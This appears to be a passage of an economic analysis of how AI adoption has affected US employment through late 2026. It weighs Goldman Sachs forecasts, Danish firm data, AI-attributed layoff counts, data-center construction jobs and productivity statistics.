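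Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to rule out such explanations. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze should not produce the gap, and the result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. DeLong's explanation is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap. The checks are less able to rule out a change that affects particular occupations within a firm, such as a company canceling software projects for financial reasons and so needing fewer junior programmers.

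Survey data from summer 2026 seem to suggest otherwise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August was no higher than in earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not increased significantly either.

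Both findings could be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the payroll figures for programmers and counts as employed in the survey. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates in general, most of whom may never have wanted the jobs where the payroll gap appeared. AI may be keeping young people out of certain occupations without yet leaving many more of them unemployed.

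The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from Denmark, where researchers can see which firms use it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study for the Danish central bank, compared firms' employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below that trend than employment at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. At these smaller firms, the shortfall was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others.

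However, Bonin and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's AI-exposed industries to firms' adoption of AI. If the US is similar, much of the weakness in call centers and software has other causes.

### High-risk occupations with no visible loss

Customer service shows the clearest match between ranking and outcome. The match is less clear for programmers, because Goldman's evidence covers technology work in general and the losses fall mostly on young workers. Employment in office administration was already below trend in 2025, which fits the high ranking of administrative assistants. In December 2026, Lichtenberg reported that Goldman saw AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

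Goldman ranked accountants, auditors, legal assistants and credit analysts among the most threatened occupations, but none of these accounts mentions them. They may still have lost jobs. Most of the evidence covers whole industries, and an industry's total can hide a loss in one occupation, particularly if firms are only hiring fewer beginners. But nothing on the scale of the call-center shortfall has shown up. Graphic designers and management consultants were not among Goldman's published examples of high-risk occupations, yet their industries were among the first to weaken.

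One reason Goldman has given for the missing job losses is that the occupations AI threatened most were already short of workers, so firms could automate some of the work without cutting staff, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Peng and a colleague, Walker, warned that the next stage of adoption would probably require more adjustment from workers. On that view, accountants and legal assistants may only be affected later. They may also be safer than the ranking implied, and the data do not yet show which is true.

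### Twenty-five occupations hit by earlier technologies

To gauge how bad the losses could become, Briggs looked back in October 2026 at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Their employment fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived, Zhao reported. Photo processors did worst, losing nearly 60% of their jobs as digital cameras spread. The others included typists, travel agents, meter readers, bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeepers.

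Briggs chose these occupations because technology had cut demand for their labor especially sharply. The 25% is therefore close to an upper limit for the jobs that AI affects most, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every occupation on the high-risk list. The sample includes only occupations known to have lost work, so it doesn't measure how many others faced a similar threat and kept their jobs. Proofreaders, though, are on both the historical list and the 2025 one, and telephone operators and bill collectors are on both the historical list and Peng's.

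The losses came mostly from people leaving or losing existing jobs. The share of workers who left each year rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. By contrast, AI so far appears to have reduced employment mainly through less hiring of young people, while experienced workers have largely kept their jobs. Either AI is changing employment in a new way, or the larger losses have yet to begin.

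A recession would be one likely trigger for job losses. Lichtenberg reported that employment in the 25 occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If a downturn raised unemployment by 3 points, an occupation that would otherwise have lost 25% of its jobs would lose about 37%.

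## What economy-wide data have shown since August 2025

When Briggs and Dong published their forecast in August 2025, AI had had almost no visible effect on national labor statistics. Goldman Sachs reported that 9.3% of companies were using generative AI in production, and that exposure to AI had no significant correlation with job growth, unemployment, layoffs, working hours or pay. By December 2026, industries that used more AI tended to have higher unemployment and slower job growth, but the national unemployment rate had fallen.

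### How many workplaces use AI

Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker is a regular report based on a Census Bureau survey of businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the share of companies using AI to produce goods or services rose from 7.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.2% in the second. In December 2026, the tracker showed adoption at 25.0% of establishments, according to Lichtenberg.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover AI use "in any business function", so the near-tripling in reported adoption probably overstates the real increase. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements but does not use AI to make bread could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The published figures do not separate the effect of the new wording from real growth.

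Readings taken after the change are safer to compare. *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported adoption of just under 19% in March 2026, and Puresource News reported 19.5% in June. Adoption grew at about 8 percentage points a year from March to December. At that pace, every establishment would be using some AI in a little over nine years, about two years later than the older figures implied but still close to Goldman's ten-year adoption period.

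Firms have so far adopted AI faster than they expected. In June they predicted 22.7% adoption within six months, 2.3 points too low. In December they predicted 28.2% by mid-2027. (Lichtenberg's phrase "another 28.2%" makes this sound like an addition to the 25.0%, but the June figures show that it is the expected total.)

Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of adopting firms used AI for only a few business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, but adoption growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) described a survey in which 47% of companies were using AI to raise revenue and productivity, and 11% to reduce headcount.

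### When a link with unemployment appeared

For months after the forecast, Goldman kept finding no effect on the labor market as a whole. In December 2025, its economist Ronnie Walker still found no economy-wide relationship between AI exposure and labor-market outcomes, according to *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025). But Walker found that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others. Fortune reported that by March 2026, openings had fallen 12% over the past year at these companies and 8% at all companies, while the correlation between AI adoption and broad labor-market outcomes remained small and insignificant.

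Goldman's October 2026 note reported a statistically significant correlation between higher AI adoption and higher unemployment among service industries. Industries with higher adoption also had slightly slower job growth, but that link was not yet statistically significant. By December both links were significant, with the link to job growth covering industries outside manufacturing.

These correlations are modest evidence that AI is reducing employment. They compare industries, and those that adopted AI fastest include technology, which had overhired during the pandemic. An industry could therefore have both high adoption and rising unemployment even if AI had displaced nobody. The case would be stronger if the same link held after leaving out technology. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a late October memo that partly addresses this,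 in which Goldman said that AI's effects had become more visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

In May 2026, Oxford Economics independently found that AI's effects on national productivity and the labor market were "mostly muted", which it attributed to how little most firms used AI. The effects could grow if firms use AI for more of their work.

### Goldman's estimates of the monthly drag

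Goldman has also estimated how much AI reduces monthly job growth. These estimates cover different parts of the economy, so they do not form a single series.

| Date of estimate | Drag on job growth per month | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5,000–10,000 | Most exposed industries, during 2025 |
| April 2026 | 16,000 | Occupations across the economy, after counting jobs that AI helped create |
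| June 2026 | about 11,000 | Industries with established uses of AI |
| October 2026 | about 10,000 | Most exposed industries, over the previous three months |

The February range comes from Fine Day Radio's report. 赵 does not say outright that October's figure is monthly, but its size fits the earlier estimates. The fall from 16,000 to 10,000 does not show that the drag is easing. April's estimate can include a hospital billing clerk's job lost to AI, but an estimate limited to the most exposed industries will probably miss it.

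The April estimate is the most informative because it allows for gains as well as losses. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) describes how Elsie Peng used her scores for how far AI could replace or assist workers in each occupation to estimate how each effect had changed employment over the past year. She estimated that assisting workers added about 9,000 jobs a month, but that the net effect was a loss of 16,000 a month. If the two effects add up, replacing workers eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month.

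Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. A drag of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 over a year, or about 0.11% of a workforce of 168 million, so the two estimates are consistent if most of the missing jobs left someone out of work. Goldman's baseline forecast is a rise of 0.5 to 0.6 points.

Peng thought the true drag was probably smaller, because her method did not fully capture hiring for data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. The drag also includes jobs that firms never created, so it does not mean 16,000 people a month lost their jobs to AI.

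### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count of announced cuts. Its monthly count peaked at 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts employers announced that month. By October it had fallen to 1,265, the lowest of the year and close to Goldman's figure of about 1,200.

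AI adoption grew between May and October, so the 97% fall in layoffs attributed to AI can hardly reflect a similar fall in AI's effect on jobs. A few large announcements probably drove the peak. Companies may also have become less willing to blame AI for layoffs after public alarm in the spring, or had less reason to cut staff overall.

The count leaves out much of what displacement could involve, because a company can freeze hiring, never advertise a vacancy or let a team shrink as people leave without announcing a layoff. Small firms rarely make public announcements. A similar count in Denmark would also have missed the slower hiring at small firms that adopted AI.

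Other problems push the number up. Employers may credit AI for cuts caused by weak sales or earlier overhiring, because investors are likely to welcome automation. Firms also cut staff to pay for AI before it can do the employees' work. Andy Challenger, of the firm that compiles the monthly count, argued in April that AI was taking the budget for these jobs even where it was not doing the work. Such cuts result from AI spending but are not displacement by automation. Some announced cuts may never happen, and Faisal (2026) noted in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how it compiles its total.

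According to Zhao, Goldman nevertheless recommends tracking AI-related layoffs as an early indicator of displacement, because departures outweighed slower hiring in earlier transitions. But if AI keeps working mainly through slower hiring of young people, layoffs could stay low while employment in exposed occupations keeps lagging behind other occupations.

### Extra construction jobs

In the same December tracker, Dong and Briggs estimated that construction work exposed to data centers had gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. Their estimate had been 216,000 in March and 212,000 in June.

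The 208,000 layoffs cannot be subtracted from the 319,000 construction jobs to get a net gain of 111,000. The layoff figure is the total number of job cuts over three and a half years, and many of those workers will have found other jobs since. The construction figure is an estimate of how many more jobs exist now than the trend would have produced. The two figures also cover different periods, and the layoff figure omits hiring that never took place.

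It is better to compare the monthly drag with monthly construction hiring, since both are departures from a trend. In June, Puresource News put the gain from data-center construction at about 9,000 jobs a month. 赵 reported in October that AI-related construction hiring had largely offset the shortfall of about 10,000 in the most exposed industries. On this measure, AI's direct effect on total employment has been close to zero, although this depends on companies continuing to build. Peng's wider estimate of the drag would leave a small net loss.

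### Unemployment, payrolls and productivity

The latest national figures do not suggest a wave of technological unemployment. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). A year earlier it was 4.5%. In March 2026 Goldman expected the rate to edge up to 4.5% during the year, so unemployment was lower than the bank predicted.

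Job growth was much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The monthly figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) add up to a gain of 760,000 over twelve months, or about 63,000 a month. Monthly figures also change substantially after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* predates revisions to September and October that lowered its total by 78,000, to 807,000. Those revisions are several times larger than any of Goldman's estimates of AI's monthly drag on job growth, which is one reason the drag is hard to see in the national total.

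The workforce has also shrunk, which the low unemployment rate of 4.0% does not show. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8% in a year, and the labor force lost 1 million people, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). If that share had stayed at 62.5% and all the additional people had been looking for work, unemployment would be about 5%. This is an extreme case, since many of those who left had retired. But the unemployment rate would also exclude people who lost a job to AI and gave up looking.

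Productivity matters even more to Goldman's forecast, because the 6–7% depends on it. To raise productivity 15% over ten years, AI must add about 1.4% a year to output per hour, on top of other growth. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already adding 1.4 points, everything else would account for only 0.7, so AI's contribution is probably still well below the required pace.

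This is not surprising at the current level of use. Academic studies that Goldman compiled found an average productivity gain of 23% from generative AI, according to Puresource News. If a quarter of workplaces got that gain on a tenth of their work, national output per hour would rise by only about 0.6% in total. Goldman says most of AI's productivity gains are still to come, so the present figures neither confirm the 15% nor rule it out.

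### Other reasons for weak hiring

Briggs told Goldman Sachs that two other shocks explained the hiring slowdown of late 2025. Uncertainty over tariffs had made employers less confident, and immigration had slowed dramatically. Walker's findings support the tariff explanation. Companies that talked most about tariffs had also cut job openings disproportionately, and some planned to offset tariff costs by hiring less or by investing in AI. A tariff can therefore lead to a job cut that the employer later describes as an AI saving, so the two causes can't always be separated.

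Lower immigration and AI can both slow job growth. But lower immigration leaves fewer people competing for work, which tends to lower unemployment and raise wages, while displacement by AI reduces employers' demand for workers, which should, at least for a time, raise unemployment and lower wages. AP reported that, with immigration down and baby boomers retiring, some economists think the US may need almost no new jobs each month to hold unemployment steady. That would explain how unemployment fell while payrolls barely grew.

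Hourly wages rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, down from 3.9% a year earlier and below inflation of 3.7%. A shortage of workers alone does not explain this slowdown, since it should have led employers to offer larger raises. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw an economy at or near full employment, whereas Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" market. Long's description fits the wage figures better. In such a market, few people lose their jobs, which keeps unemployment low, but workers see few openings elsewhere and have little power to bargain for raises.

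AI could be one reason employers are hiring so little, though Goldman's own estimates suggest it is a minor one. If Peng's drag of 16,000 a month applied throughout the past year, job growth without AI would still have been slow, averaging about 79,000 a month instead of 63,000.

### Why the layoff count cannot settle a ten-year forecast

Goldman's original estimate of 6–7% is about 11 million people. The 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI are less than 2% of that number and about 0.12% of the workforce. Eleven million displacements spread evenly over ten years would be about 92,000 a month, more than twice the record that Challenger reported for May 2026.

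The count captures only part of the displacement, and ordinary turnover could easily hide the rest, so this comparison doesn't establish that the forecast was far too high. By Briggs's figures, the US labor market destroys 29 million jobs a year. Displacing another 1.1 million a year would raise that by about 4%, mostly through departures that no company announces or attributes to AI.

Only 16 months of the ten years had passed by December 2026, and displacement may not happen evenly. If it follows the spread of AI through firms' work, most of it would come later. Goldman's June ratio allows a rough adjustment for this. At 0.5 to 0.6 points of job destruction for each 1% of productivity, displacing 0.12% of workers corresponds to a productivity gain from AI of only about 0.2%. A gain that small would not show up in national statistics, so the layoff count is compatible with Goldman's forecast.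 It is equally compatible with a final total of 2%, since AI's full effect on productivity is still unknown.

A more useful test would be whether job destruction rises once AI's contribution to productivity is large enough to measure. If AI added more than a percentage point a year to productivity for several years and job destruction barely changed, Goldman's ratio would be too high. Even then, a healthy economy would be a poor test of how many workers AI will eventually displace, because Briggs found that firms tend to automate during downturns.
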